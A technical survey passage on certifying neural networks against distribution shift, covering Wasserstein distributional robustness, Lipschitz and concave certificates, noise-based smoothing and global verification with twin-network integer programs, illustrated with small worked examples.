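A ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so no finite L bounds how fast the slope changes there, and no penalty can remove the jump. Suppose the loss is the output of a single ReLU, with a data point at −0.1 and λ = 1. The slope of the penalized loss at the data point is zero, so gradient ascent stays there and gives φ = 0. But moving to 0.4 gives a loss of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.25, so φ is really 0.15. At ρ² = 0.25, the false value leads to a "certificate" of 0.25, although moving the point to 0.4 uses exactly the allowed squared distance and produces a loss of 0.4. Raising λ shrinks the region where this happens but doesn't eliminate it, because any data point less than 1/(4λ) below the kink is still affected.

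The exponential linear unit (ELU) avoids this. It equals t for positive t and eᵗ − 1 otherwise, so its slope changes gradually and its curvature never exceeds 1. With the same data point and λ = 1, the penalized output is strongly concave. Gradient ascent starts with a slope of about 0.9 and moves the input to 0.4, where the penalized output reaches its correct maximum, 0.15. Sinha and colleagues suggest replacing ReLUs with ELUs or sigmoids for this reason.

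They support the advice with a hardness result that they credit largely to Katz and colleagues. Finding the worst perturbation within a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof encodes 3-SAT, a logic problem, in the weights of a network. They also cite this result for the penalized problem, but the proof covers only the version with a box. The result concerns the hardest networks, so particular ReLU networks may be easy.

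Smooth units alone do not remove the difficulty. The function ELU(kt)/k approaches a ReLU as k grows, and its curvature reaches k. A network with smooth units and large weights can therefore approximate a ReLU network, and λ must then be so large that the certificate is useful only at tiny radii.

### Experiments

The first experiment used points in the plane, drawn from a normal distribution and labelled by whether they lay inside or outside a circle of radius √2. Sinha and colleagues removed the points near the circle to leave a gap between the classes, which left about 70% of the data in the inner class. They trained networks with two hidden layers of four and two units, once with ReLUs and once with ELUs. They set λ = 2, which made the inner problem strongly concave over the training data for the ELU network. They compared their method with ordinary training and with the fast gradient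 method, which moves each example a fixed distance in the direction given by a linear approximation. They set that distance to ρ̂ to make the comparison fair.

Distributional training pushed the boundary further outward than either alternative, which makes sense because most of the probability mass an adversary could move across the boundary lies inside it. The boundary was nearly symmetric around the centre with ELUs but lopsided with ReLUs. The paper attributes the lopsidedness to the missing guarantee. The network's structure may also have contributed, because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and its boundary consists of straight segments, which form only a rough polygon when there are so few units.

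The second experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and a network with three convolutional layers of ELUs. Sinha and colleagues set λ to about 0.37, which is 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image (9.21). At this value the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. All the training methods reached at least 99% accuracy on unperturbed test images. Under projected gradient attacks, which move each image within a fixed distance, every adversarially trained network did better than the ordinary one, and the distributionally trained network made the fewest errors. For a given λ, an adversary also moved the test images much less when attacking the distributionally trained network than when attacking the others, in some cases by orders of magnitude, which is a sign of small gradients near the data.

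For both data sets, the paper plots the certificate alongside the worst-case loss on test data. The two curves nearly meet around ρ̂, and the certificate is higher elsewhere. These plots are weaker evidence than they seem. The certificate is computed from the training data, and a guarantee about the distribution behind those data requires an added term for sampling error. The plots omit that term, so the plotted certificate guarantees nothing about test data. The worst-case loss is estimated by gradient ascent at a range of values of λ, and where λ is too small for strong concavity, the estimate may be below the true worst case.

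The same paper offers a way to avoid the first problem by computing φ on the test images themselves. The resulting bound needs no sampling term, but it covers only distributions near that test set.

A third experiment applied the idea to reinforcement learning, using a simulated agent that balances a pole on a cart for up to 400 time steps. During training, an adversary shifted the simulated state in a harmful direction, subject to a penalty for doing so. The robust agent and an ordinary one both lasted about 400 steps in the original simulation. When Sinha and colleagues doubled the mass of the pole, the robust agent lasted 334 steps on average and the ordinary one 150. With gravity five times as strong, the averages were 399 and 190. These gains are large, but they are not certified.

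### Curvature has to be known away from the data

Gradient ascent may have stopped too early on the 2% of training images outside the 98%. The effect on the certificate depends on how much loss gradient ascent missed. If it understated φ by 5 for each of those images, the mean would be too low by 0.1, which is probably more than the average loss of a network that classifies 99% of unperturbed images correctly.

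The other 98% raise a subtler problem. Sinha and colleagues propose an approximate check for concavity, which computes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at each training point. A Hessian gives the curvature at only one input, but the proof needs a bound on curvature everywhere the adversary might move that input, because a higher peak could lie some distance away. Checking the training points therefore provides evidence that the certificate is right, but it cannot replace the bound.

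If the loss can rise by at most M from its value at a data point, the adversary never moves further than √(M/λ) from that point, because beyond that distance the penalty would exceed the gain. With λ = 0.37 and M = 1, this distance is about 1.6. A verifier could therefore try to bound the curvature only within this distance of each image. Any overestimate would require a larger λ and reduce the radius at which the certificate is exact.

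Averaging over random noise added to the input gives a curvature bound that holds everywhere. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) combines distributional certificates with smoothed classifiers, whose output is such an average. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the averaged loss has L ≤ 0.484/σ² and slope at most 0.399/σ for any network, even one made of ReLUs. By the argument above, a λ shown to be sufficient by this bound gives an exact certificate only at radii up to about 0.82σ. A larger radius requires more noise, which usually reduces accuracy. The average also has to be estimated from random samples, so the resulting bound holds with high probability rather than certainty.

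### Larger budgets, and work since 2025

When Sinha and colleagues halved λ on MNIST to train against a stronger adversary, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the images. They say their method then becomes a heuristic like the others. It also did worse than standard adversarial training against attacks with large budgets, especially attacks that limited the largest change to any pixel. Even at small radii, subtracting the square of this largest change from the loss need not produce strong concavity, because the square does not curve in every direction. For this distance, they offer only a heuristic search.

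Several recent methods allow richer sets of distributions or losses but still require solving the inner problem. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a generator to produce the worst-case distribution. Its convergence theorem assumes that an oracle returns a global maximizer at every step, because gradient ascent might not find one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) searches over distributions that a diffusion model can generate. It guarantees only local convergence of the overall training problem, because a global guarantee is usually hard to obtain. Neither result gives the upper bound needed to certify a general deep network.

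The inner problem can be tractable at any radius for losses with special structure. *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points to losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions. For convex losses, it cites finite upper approximations, but their size typically grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates, and an image has hundreds or more. Deep networks generally fit neither description in a useful way.

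*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) comes closest to removing the limits, with a method that needs neither a smooth loss nor a small radius. Let Δᵢ(t) be the largest rise in loss within distance t of data point zᵢ, and let Δ(t) be the largest Δᵢ(t) over all data points. For a ball of order p, plot Δ against tᵖ and draw the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the plot. The average loss on the data plus the height of this curve at ρᵖ is an upper bound on the worst case.

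With one data point, the bound is exact. In the quadratic example, Δ(t) = t + t²/2 is concave as a function of t², so the method gives (1 + ρ)²/2 at every radius without choosing λ. It also gives the correct value of 0.4 for the ReLU example where gradient ascent got stuck. With several data points, the bound can be much too large because it treats every point as if it were as sensitive as the most sensitive one. In the earlier example with errors at distances 1 and 4, the order-1 bound is exact at ρ = 0.25, but at ρ = 1 it is 1, while the true worst-case error rate is 0.625.

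Computing Δ exactly means solving a local worst-case problem at every distance, which Chu acknowledges is often intractable for a complex network. The practical version replaces Δ with an upper bound, built layer by layer from limits on how much each layer's output can change when its input moves a given distance.

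## Certificates from bounds on how fast the output changes

The simplest limit on how much a network's output can change is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the loss never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. It gives a distributional certificate at any radius without searching for the worst input. However, it is hard to find an L that is both correct and small enough to be useful.

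### The straight-line bound

Suppose that ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z) ≤ L·d(z, z′) for any two data points with the same label. Take any distribution Q in the order-1 ball of radius ρ, couple it with the data in the cheapest way, and average this inequality over the coupled pairs:

E[ℓ(z′)] − E[ℓ(z)] ≤ L·E[d(z, z′)] ≤ Lρ.

The worst mean loss over the ball is therefore at most the observed mean loss plus Lρ. The dual formula gives this same bound at λ = L, where no move can add more loss than the penalty takes away, so every φ(zᵢ) equals ℓ(zᵢ). Balls of higher order with the same radius lie inside this one, so the bound holds for them too. Unlike the certificate of Sinha and colleagues, this bound works for ReLU networks and large radii.

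The usual way to find L is to multiply the norms of the layers' weight matrices. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU never moves two values further apart. The scores therefore change by at most the product of the norms times the change in the input. The two-class cross-entropy log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) changes by at most 1 per unit of the margin m, so applying it to the margin does not increase the bound.

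For the network with four hidden units from the first section, we measure distance by the larger of the changes to x₁ and x₂. The first layer can stretch a change by a factor of up to 2, and the second by up to 4. The margin 3b₁ + b₂ can change by up to 4 times the larger of the changes to b₁ and b₂. Multiplying these factors gives a bound of 2 · 4 · 4 = 32 on how fast the margin can change with the input.

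This overstates the truth because the maxima cannot occur together. Changing a₁ by 2 requires x₁ and x₂ to move in the same direction, whereas changing a₂ by 2 requires them to move in opposite directions. The product allows both at once. It also ignores units that are off and pass nothing on. Writing out the margin in each region of the plane gives the exact figure:

| Region | Units that are on | Margin | Largest change per unit |
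|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > \|x₂\| and x₁ > 3x₂ | all four | 13x₁ − 9x₂ | 22 |
| x₂ < x₁ < 3x₂ | a₁, a₂, b₁ | 12x₁ − 6x₂ | 18 |
| x₂ > \|x₁\| | a₁, b₁ | 3x₁ + 3x₂ | 6 |
| x₂ < −\|x₁\| | a₂, b₁, b₂ | 11x₁ − 11x₂ | 22 |
| x₁ < −\|x₂\| | none | 0 | 0 |

The exact constant of the margin is 22, so the product of the norms is about 45% too high. Such errors compound with depth. If each norm in a 50-layer network is 20% larger than the actual stretching, the product is about 9,000 times too large.

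### An exact constant can still be too large

The certificate is still loose when the exact constant, 22, replaces the product, 32. Let the data consist of the single point (1, 0) with label 1, and let ρ = 0.1 and p = 1. The observed loss is almost zero, so the certificate is 3.2 with the product and 2.2 with the exact constant. The adversary does best by moving a tenth of the weight to (0, 0), where the scores tie and the loss is log 2, so the true worst case is about 0.069. The margin is never negative in this network, so the loss at label 1 is at most log 2, about 0.69, at every input, and both certificates exceed even this limit.

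Le and colleagues give a cleaner example with one input and a single data point at 2. The loss is |x| when |x| ≤ 1 and ½|x| + ½ otherwise. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, because the slope is 1 between 0 and 1. The loss is 1.5 at the data point but at most 1 in the steeper region, where |x| ≤ 1. Moving the point left lowers the loss at first and never raises it as much as moving the same distance right, which adds ½ per unit. The true worst case is therefore 1.5 + ρ/2 for every ρ, while the certificate is 1.5 + ρ.

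In both examples L is the steepest slope anywhere, but the adversary has to start from the data and needs a high average slope over the whole move. The straight-line bound is exact when a steep slope continues however far the adversary moves a point. This happens in the small network if the point (1, 0) has label 2. Moving it by t in the direction (1, −1) raises the margin of the wrong class from 13 to 13 + 22t for every t ≥ 0, and the loss rises with it. The worst-case loss is then 13 + 22ρ (up to a few millionths), which equals the certified bound.

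### The maximum over activation patterns

The table generalizes to any ReLU network. An activation pattern lists which units are on. Wherever the pattern stays the same, the network is a linear function plus a constant, and the matrix of its slopes is

J = W_{H+1} D_H W_H ⋯ D₁ W₁,

where the W's are the weight matrices, H is the number of hidden layers, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Le and colleagues build on a theorem by Jordan and Dimakis (2020), which gives the exact Lipschitz constant of the scores as the largest norm of J over all patterns that some input produces. The theorem excludes only a negligible set of networks with specially arranged weights. To get from the scores to the cross-entropy, Le and colleagues multiply by 2^(1/r), where r is the exponent of the norm on the inputs. This factor is √2 for Euclidean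 distance and 1 for the largest coordinate change. The resulting L gives an upper bound of the observed mean loss plus Lρ.

They also prove a lower bound of the same form, with a constant l in place of L. An adversary moves a tiny fraction of one data point's weight very far in a direction along which no unit ever switches. The loss then keeps rising at a constant rate, and the budget allows a smaller fraction to move farther. The constant l is the largest such rate. The two bounds are equal if the steepest direction in the steepest region is one the adversary can follow indefinitely, as in the label-2 example.

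The lower bound requires two conditions. First, the formula takes the maximum over all classes, and the data must contain a point of the maximizing class because the proof moves weight from such a point. With only label-1 data, the formula would still give l = 22 for the small network, although the loss can't exceed log 2. Second, inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the proof does not show that the certificate is tight for images.

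Le and colleagues state a similar pair of bounds for networks with smooth units, where l is the steepest rate of change at any single input, but the lower bound can fail. For example, suppose the two scores are tanh(x) and −tanh(x), with one data point at 0 and label 1. The observed loss is log 2 and the steepest rate is 2, so the lower bound at ρ = 1 is about 2.69. But the margin always lies between −2 and 2, which keeps the loss below log(1 + e²), about 2.13. The proof reuses the argument for ReLU networks, in which the slope stays constant along the ray, but a smooth network's slope can vary. The upper bound is unaffected.

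### How far "tractable" reaches

Le and colleagues describe their characterization for ReLU networks as exact and tractable. The formula gives the exact Lipschitz constant of the scores, but whether anyone can compute it depends on the number of patterns, which can double with every hidden unit. The small network has 16 conceivable patterns, and the table lists the five that occur. A network with 1,000 hidden units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, about 10³⁰¹.

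The paper calls it "impractical" to scan all inputs and their patterns, and it offers a version of the lower bound that uses only the patterns at the data points. This version is still a valid lower bound because leaving out a pattern cannot increase the maximum. The same shortcut doesn't work for the upper bound, because a missed pattern might be the steepest one, which would make the certificate false. Large networks therefore have to rely on an overestimate of L, such as the product of norms.

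The paper uses a classifier with two inputs, two classes and one hidden layer of eight units to illustrate the case where the bounds coincide. Each unit switches along a line in the plane, and eight lines divide a plane into at most 37 regions, so the regions are easy to list in full. For the image classifiers, the paper reports only accuracies under attack, without certified values. Readers therefore can't tell how close the certificate comes to, for example, the 32.90% accuracy of WRN-94-16 under attack.

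When a classifier makes an error, it gives the true class a probability of at most ½, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2. Dividing a certified mean loss by log 2 gives a bound on the error rate. At ρ = 8/255, the radius of the CIFAR-10 tests, the term Lρ alone reaches log 2 when L is about 22. A network with a larger L has no guarantee on its error rate at that radius, even if its observed loss is zero. The classifiers in these tests were not built to have a small L, though researchers can train networks that way.

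For Transformers, the paper bounds how fast the output changes by a product over layers, using a bound on attention from Castin and colleagues (2024). Apart from constants that depend on the weights, this product grows like n^(H/2), where n is the input dimension and H is the depth. With n = 100 and H = 12, this factor is 10¹². A certificate of that size is valid but too large to be informative about the loss observed in practice.

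### Slopes at the data points

If the steepest slope anywhere is too pessimistic, an obvious alternative is to use the slopes where the data are. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, do this for image classifiers. Let gᵢ be the size of the loss gradient at data point zᵢ, in the norm dual to the one that measures distance. For a very short move of length tᵢ, the loss rises by at most about gᵢtᵢ. The adversary therefore wants to make the mean of gᵢtᵢ as large as possible while the mean of tᵢᵖ stays within ρᵖ. Hölder's inequality gives the answer:

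worst mean loss = observed mean loss + Υρ + o(ρ), where Υ = (mean of gᵢ^q)^(1/q) and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

If two data points have gradients 1 and 3, Υ is their average, 2, for order ∞. For order 2, it is their root mean square, about 2.24, because the adversary can move the second point three times as far as the first. The formula comes from *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2020), which proves it as a derivative at radius zero for finite orders above 1 and applies it to option prices, statistical estimates and neural networks.

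The term o(ρ) stands for an error that becomes negligible relative to ρ as ρ shrinks to zero, but it does not bound the error at any particular radius. In the small network, the gradient at (1, 0) with label 1 is about 0.00005, so the estimated worst loss at ρ = 0.1 and p = 2 is about 0.000007. Moving a hundredth of the weight to (0, 0) shifts the distribution by √(0.01 · 1²) = 0.1, exactly the allowed radius, and produces a mean loss of 0.0069, nearly a thousand times the estimate. The derivative is correct, but it describes the worst case only at radii far below 0.0001. With p = 1, the formula would fail even in the limit, because the adversary can always move a little weight a long way, however small ρ is.

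A bound on curvature would turn the first-order estimate into a certificate. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, a move of length t raises the loss by at most gᵢt + βt²/2. For the Wasserstein distance of order 2, the worst mean loss is then at most the observed mean plus Υρ + βρ²/2. For the loss z²/2 with a data point at 1, this bound is ½ + ρ + ρ²/2, which is the exact worst case. The first-order estimate is ½ + ρ, which is too low at every positive radius. But for deep networks β is at least as hard to bound as L, and for ReLU networks it is infinite.

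Bai and colleagues also use the estimated loss to estimate accuracy. Suppose the average loss is C on correctly classified images and W on misclassified ones. If an attack changes only the proportion of the two groups, the accuracy is (W − V)/(W − C), where V is the overall mean loss. With C = 0.1, W = 2.1 and an accuracy of 90%, V is 0.3, and an attack that raises V to 0.5 lowers the accuracy to 80%. The method requires C and W to stay nearly constant under attack, so they assume that no distribution in the ball noticeably moves the images within either group. Taken literally, this assumption excludes even an attack that shifts every correctly classified image by ρ without changing any predictions.

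The method's advantage is speed. For 100 images and the network WRN-70-16, computing these bounds took 1.46 seconds, while AutoAttack took 2,369 seconds. The bounds are not certificates in the sense used here, although Bai and colleagues call them "certified". In their own tests at a radius of 8/255, the "lower bound" on accuracy was higher for some networks than the accuracy that remained under attack. An attack finds real errors, so the worst-case accuracy is at most the accuracy under attack, and a valid lower bound cannot exceed it. The paper acknowledges that the results are asymptotic and hold only for small attacks. Within that range, the bounds are a quick way to rank networks or to decide which ones to put through a slower test.

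### Letting the line bend

Unlike these estimates, the concave certificate of Chu holds at every radius. For order 1, it replaces the straight line Lρ with the lowest concave curve on or above Δ(t), the largest rise in loss within distance t of any data point. Since L is a Lipschitz constant, Δ(t) ≤ Lt, and because the line Lt is concave, the curve never rises above it. The Lipschitz certificate is thus a special case, and it is often looser than necessary. In the example with the data point at 2, the largest rise is t/2, so the curve gives the true value ρ/2. For the small network with label 1, the curve gives 0.069 at ρ = 0.1, which is also exact.

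The same theorem also gives a lower bound on the worst case, which limits how much the certificate could be improved. For this bound, the adversary divides the budget equally among the data points and moves a share (ρ/t)ᵖ of each point's weight to the one distance t ≥ ρ that raises the expected loss most. In the earlier example with errors at distances 1 and 4, and with ρ = 0.25 and p = 1, the adversary moves a quarter of the first point's weight and a sixteenth of the second's, for an error rate of 0.156. The true worst case is 0.25, which the adversary reaches by using the whole budget on the first point.

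In the layer-by-layer version for large networks, each layer has its own concave function F(t), which bounds the distance between two outputs whose inputs are t apart. The bound from one layer is the input to the next layer's function. For a layer of sigmoid units, with distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, F(t) = tanh(t/4), and the Lipschitz bound is t/4. The two agree to within 0.03% at t = 0.1, but at t = 20 F(t) is about 1, while the Lipschitz bound is 5.

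The gain is larger for normalization layers, which divide a vector by roughly its own size and are standard in Transformers. They add a small constant c under the square root to avoid division by zero, and their Lipschitz constant is 1/√c, or 316 for c = 0.00001, a common order of magnitude. But an output with n coordinates has length at most √n, so two outputs are at most 2√n apart. Chu's curve, t/√(t²/(4n) + c) for inputs a distance t apart, includes this limit. For n = 100 and t = 0.1 it gives 16.9, compared with 31.6 from the Lipschitz constant, and it stays below 20 for every t. Softmax and attention layers with bounded inputs also get curves that bend.

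For ReLU units, linear layers and the cross-entropy loss, the curves are straight lines with the ordinary Lipschitz constants as slopes, so the layer-by-layer method gives the product of norms again for a plain ReLU network. Where the curves do bend, they start with the same slope as the lines, so the bound improves only once the budget, multiplied by the norms of the earlier layers, is large enough to reach the bend. In deep networks with large weights, that can happen at a modest radius, but the bound may already be useless by then.

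### Adding noise to obtain a bound for any network

One can alter a network so that its output cannot change fast, instead of measuring how fast a given network's output can change. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) does this by adding Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, to each input before classifying it. Distances are Euclidean. Let c(x, y) be the probability that the network gives the correct label y after noise is added to x. The average of c over the data is the accuracy of the noisy classifier.

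Consider two inputs x and x′ at distance t. After noise, each becomes a Gaussian cloud, and the clouds overlap. Within the overlap the network cannot tell which input it started from, so c(x, y) and c(x′, y) differ by at most the share of each cloud that does not overlap with the other. Only the direction from x to x′ matters, since the clouds are identical in all others. Along that direction they are two bell curves whose centres are t apart, and the curves cross halfway between. The part of one that lies outside the other has weight

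ψ(t) = Φ(t/2σ) − Φ(−t/2σ) = 2Φ(t/2σ) − 1,

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u.

The bound for pairs of inputs extends to any distribution Q in the order-1 ball by averaging over the coupling between the data and Q with the smallest average distance. The change in accuracy is at most the average of ψ(t) over this coupling. Because ψ is concave, Jensen's inequality bounds this average by ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(ρ). Accuracy therefore falls by at most 2Φ(ρ/2σ) − 1. For ρ = σ = 0.5, this is 2Φ(0.5) − 1, or about 0.383. A classifier that gets 75% of noisy images right is then guaranteed to get at least about 37% right under any distribution in the ball.

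The slope of ψ at zero is 0.399/σ, the limit that applies to any averaged loss between 0 and 1. A Lipschitz certificate would extend this slope as a straight line, whereas ψ bends:

| ρ/σ | Largest fall in accuracy, ψ(ρ) | Straight line, 0.399ρ/σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.199 |
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.399 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| 3 | 0.866 | 1.197 |

The only property of the network that the derivation uses is whether its answer is right or wrong. The certificate holds for any depth, width or type of unit, because the limit comes entirely from the overlap of the noise. Training can't reduce the fall ψ(ρ), so a better network raises the certificate only by being more accurate on noisy inputs.

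### What the noise costs

This method derives from randomized smoothing for single inputs, which classifies many noisy copies of each image and takes a vote. Kumar and colleagues need only one noisy copy per prediction because they certify the classifier's overall accuracy, not the stability of each answer. The classifier therefore runs about as fast as it did without the added noise, but it may label the same image differently on different runs.

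The guarantee is also statistical. Kumar and colleagues estimate the accuracy under noise from 100,000 samples and use a lower confidence limit that holds with 99.9% probability. This took about 25 seconds for ResNet-110, a 110-layer network, on CIFAR-10. With that many samples, the limit is at most half a percentage point below the estimate. But CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so some must be sampled more than once. The limit therefore applies to the average over those images, and a claim about the population they came from would need a separate allowance for sampling error.

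The main drawback is lower accuracy. A large σ keeps ψ(ρ) small but obscures the image, and the classifier has to be trained on noisy images to classify them accurately. Kumar and colleagues compared their certificate with an undefended network under an attack that perturbs only the images for which small changes are enough to cause errors. The certified accuracy was far higher than the undefended network's accuracy under attack. The guarantee is therefore useful in practice, though an undefended network is a weak baseline.

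The guarantee does not depend on the size of the network, but it can weaken as images get larger. The ball has to be Euclidean, whereas many benchmarks limit the largest change to any pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74. Covering the benchmark's ball of radius 8/255 therefore requires ρ = 1.74. With σ = 0.5, the bound then allows accuracy to fall by 92 percentage points, so it guarantees almost no accuracy. Larger images require an even larger ρ for the same pixel limit.

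The bound on the change in accuracy holds in both directions, so it also limits a method of protecting personal photographs. The method adds small perturbations that make the photographs "unlearnable", meaning that a network trained on them does well on other perturbed photographs but badly on clean ones. If the average perturbation is at most ρ, a noisy classifier's accuracy on clean photographs can't be more than ψ(ρ) below its accuracy on perturbed ones. When Kumar and colleagues tested this with σ = 0.4, the two accuracies stayed close even for large perturbations, but the noise substantially reduced overall accuracy.

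### Noise in colours instead of pixels

Image size is no longer a difficulty when a few numbers describe the shift. Kumar and colleagues define a colour shift by three parameters, one per colour channel. For example, the parameters (1, −1, 0) double the red values, halve the green ones and leave the blue ones unchanged, before the image is rescaled so that its brightest value is 1. The distance between two images is the length of the shortest parameter vector that turns one into the other. Even a short vector can visibly change every pixel. Adding Gaussian noise to the three parameters gives the same formula for the fall in accuracy, provided that applying two shifts in a row is equivalent to applying one shift with their parameters added together.

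Other kinds of noise give other curves. For changes in brightness and saturation, Kumar and colleagues draw the two parameters uniformly between 0 and a. Accuracy can then fall by at most ρ/a, capped at 1. Hue is an angle, so rotating it by a uniformly random amount gives the same distribution of images whatever the original hue, and the certified accuracy does not depend on ρ. A classifier that is given one randomly chosen colour channel likewise has a certified accuracy of 87.1% under colour shifts of any size.

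These guarantees apply only to the transformation they were derived for. Two images are infinitely far apart if no colour shift turns one into the other, so a camera that changes the colours and also blurs the picture slightly produces a distribution outside every ball.

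## Why exact certification over all inputs stays with small networks

A global certificate covers every input a network could receive, so it holds before anyone has seen the data. In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) wanted such a certificate for a simulated car that follows another vehicle by camera. Proving that the car will stay safe for the next few seconds means covering images the camera has not yet taken, and a local certificate can only be computed for an image that is already available. Global certificates are much harder to compute, though. Local verifiers can handle thousands of neurons, but in the paper's tests no exact global method finished a network with 64 hidden neurons within 24 hours.

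### No useful classifier is robust at every input

A classifier that predicts more than one class must change its answer under some small shift of some input. If no shift of up to 0.1 changed the class, two inputs 10 apart would have the same class, because 100 steps of 0.1 in a straight line connect them. The same argument applies to any two inputs in a box and any positive radius, so every input in the box would have the same class. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) and *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) both reject the simplest definition of global robustness for this reason.

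The argument fails if the domain has gaps wider than the radius. Photographs of cats and photographs of trucks may well form disconnected regions among all possible pixel values. But a verifier would need a formal description of those regions, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that there generally isn't one. Verifiers therefore keep the whole box, including images of pure noise, and weaken the condition instead.

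### What verifiers check instead

The oldest replacement is the limit on output change from the first section, which requires inputs at most ε apart to have outputs f at most δ apart. In the small network from that section, the margin has a Lipschitz constant of 22. Moving from (0, 0) to (ε, −ε) raises the margin by 22ε, the most this constant allows, so the smallest valid δ is 22ε.

This condition also gives a certificate over distributions. Inside a box, a move of length t can be split into at most 1 + t/ε steps of length ε or less, and each step changes the output f by at most δ. If f is the margin in a two-class problem, the cross-entropy changes no faster than f, so the mean loss rises by at most δ(1 + ρ/ε) under any distribution on the box within order-1 Wasserstein distance ρ of the data.

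Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that a limit on output change does not determine whether the class changes. It does for some inputs, because if no score can move by more than δ, the class stays the same wherever the leading score is more than 2δ ahead. They prefer a definition that includes confidence, in which every input with a margin of at least a threshold τ must keep its class under every allowed perturbation. The verifier searches for the smallest such τ.

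In the small network, the input (ε, −ε) has margin 22ε and lies within ε of a tie, so τ must exceed 22ε. For ε = 0.1 that is a margin of 2.2, or a probability of 90% for the predicted class. The input (1, 0) has margin 13, so the global guarantee covers it for shifts of up to about 0.59, although its true radius is 1. The gap arises because the same threshold applies to all inputs, including those where the margin falls fastest, so the guarantee certifies less than the true radius for the others.

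Athavale and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, measure confidence by the softmax probability instead of the margin. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* relaxes their condition, after networks that seemed secure failed it in experiments. Under the original condition, a small perturbation must not change a confident prediction to any other class. The relaxed, symmetric condition rules out such a change only if the new prediction is also confident. Suppose the threshold is 90% and a small perturbation turns "walking" at 95% into "sitting" at 55%. This violates the original condition but not the symmetric one. Allowing the change makes sense if a person reviews all predictions below 90%.

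A verifier can also narrow the question to one class, or to one class and one wrong answer. A designer may tolerate a dog classified as a cat but not as a truck. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen found that the margin needed to rule out an error differs widely between such pairs in a network that classifies handwritten digits. If a black square of five by five pixels is placed near the centre of the image, an input classified as 5 cannot turn into a 4 if its margin is above 2, but ruling out a 0 requires a margin above 13.

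Global individual fairness has the same structure, with a measure of similarity between people in place of the norm. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi et al., 2022) bounds the difference between the outputs for any two similar people. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) requires any two similar people to receive the same class. By the walking argument, a classifier can meet this stricter condition only if the similarity measure leaves gaps. For example, a model that ignores sex passes if applicants count as similar only when they differ in sex alone. But if applicants with slightly different incomes also count as similar, any model with an income cut-off fails at the cut-off.

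### Two copies of the network

All these conditions compare two runs of one network, so the verifier writes the network down twice. For a limit on output change, the encoding has four steps:

1. Give the copies separate inputs x and x′, both in the box, and the same weights.
2. Link the inputs by requiring −ε ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ ε in every coordinate i.
3. Find bounds l ≤ t ≤ u on the value t that enters each ReLU. If l ≥ 0 the output v equals t, and if u ≤ 0 it equals 0. Otherwise the neuron is unstable and gets a binary variable a, with the constraints v ≥ 0, v ≥ t, v ≤ ua and v ≤ t − l(1 − a).
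4. Maximize |f(x′) − f(x)|.

Setting a = 1 forces v = t, and a = 0 forces v = 0, so the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. Everything is linear except the requirement that each a be 0 or 1. This makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program, for which general-purpose solvers exist. If the maximum is at most δ, the network is certified. If not, the solver returns a pair of inputs that violates the condition.

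The confidence version needs one more step because a solver cannot take a constraint that begins "for every input". Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead look for the largest margin at which some perturbation still changes the class. Each pair the solver finds gives a lower bound on this margin, and each group of cases it eliminates can reduce the upper bound. If the solver stops early, the two bounds still give a valid interval.

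Benussi and colleagues extend the approach beyond ReLUs by enclosing each activation function between two piecewise-linear curves over the whole input space. Their program gives a valid worst-case bound whenever it stops, though the enclosure can make that bound looser than the true worst case. Khedr and Shoukry's verifier for ReLU classifiers is both sound and complete.

### Why almost every neuron becomes unstable

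Once the solver has fixed all the binary variables, only a linear program remains. With k binary variables, there are up to 2ᵏ such programs. For local verification, *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a complexity exponential in the number of unstable neurons, so stable neurons do not add to the exponent.

Around a single input, most neurons can be stable. In the small network, if each coordinate of (1, 0) can shift by up to 0.1, both first-layer sums stay between 0.8 and 1.2 and both second-layer sums stay positive, so the verifier needs no binary variables. If the inputs range over the whole square from −1 to 1, three of the four hidden neurons become unstable, while b₁ stays stable because it adds non-negative terms. The two copies together then need six binary variables, which allow 64 patterns.

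The same effect is larger in image networks. Suppose a neuron has 784 pixels as inputs, each between 0 and 1, with half its weights equal to 0.05, half equal to −0.05, and no bias. Its sum ranges from −19.6 to 19.6 over the whole box, so it would need a bias larger than 19.6 in absolute value to be stable. If each pixel may move by only 2/255 from a given image, the sum changes by at most about 0.31, so the neuron is stable around any image where the sum's absolute value is larger than this change.

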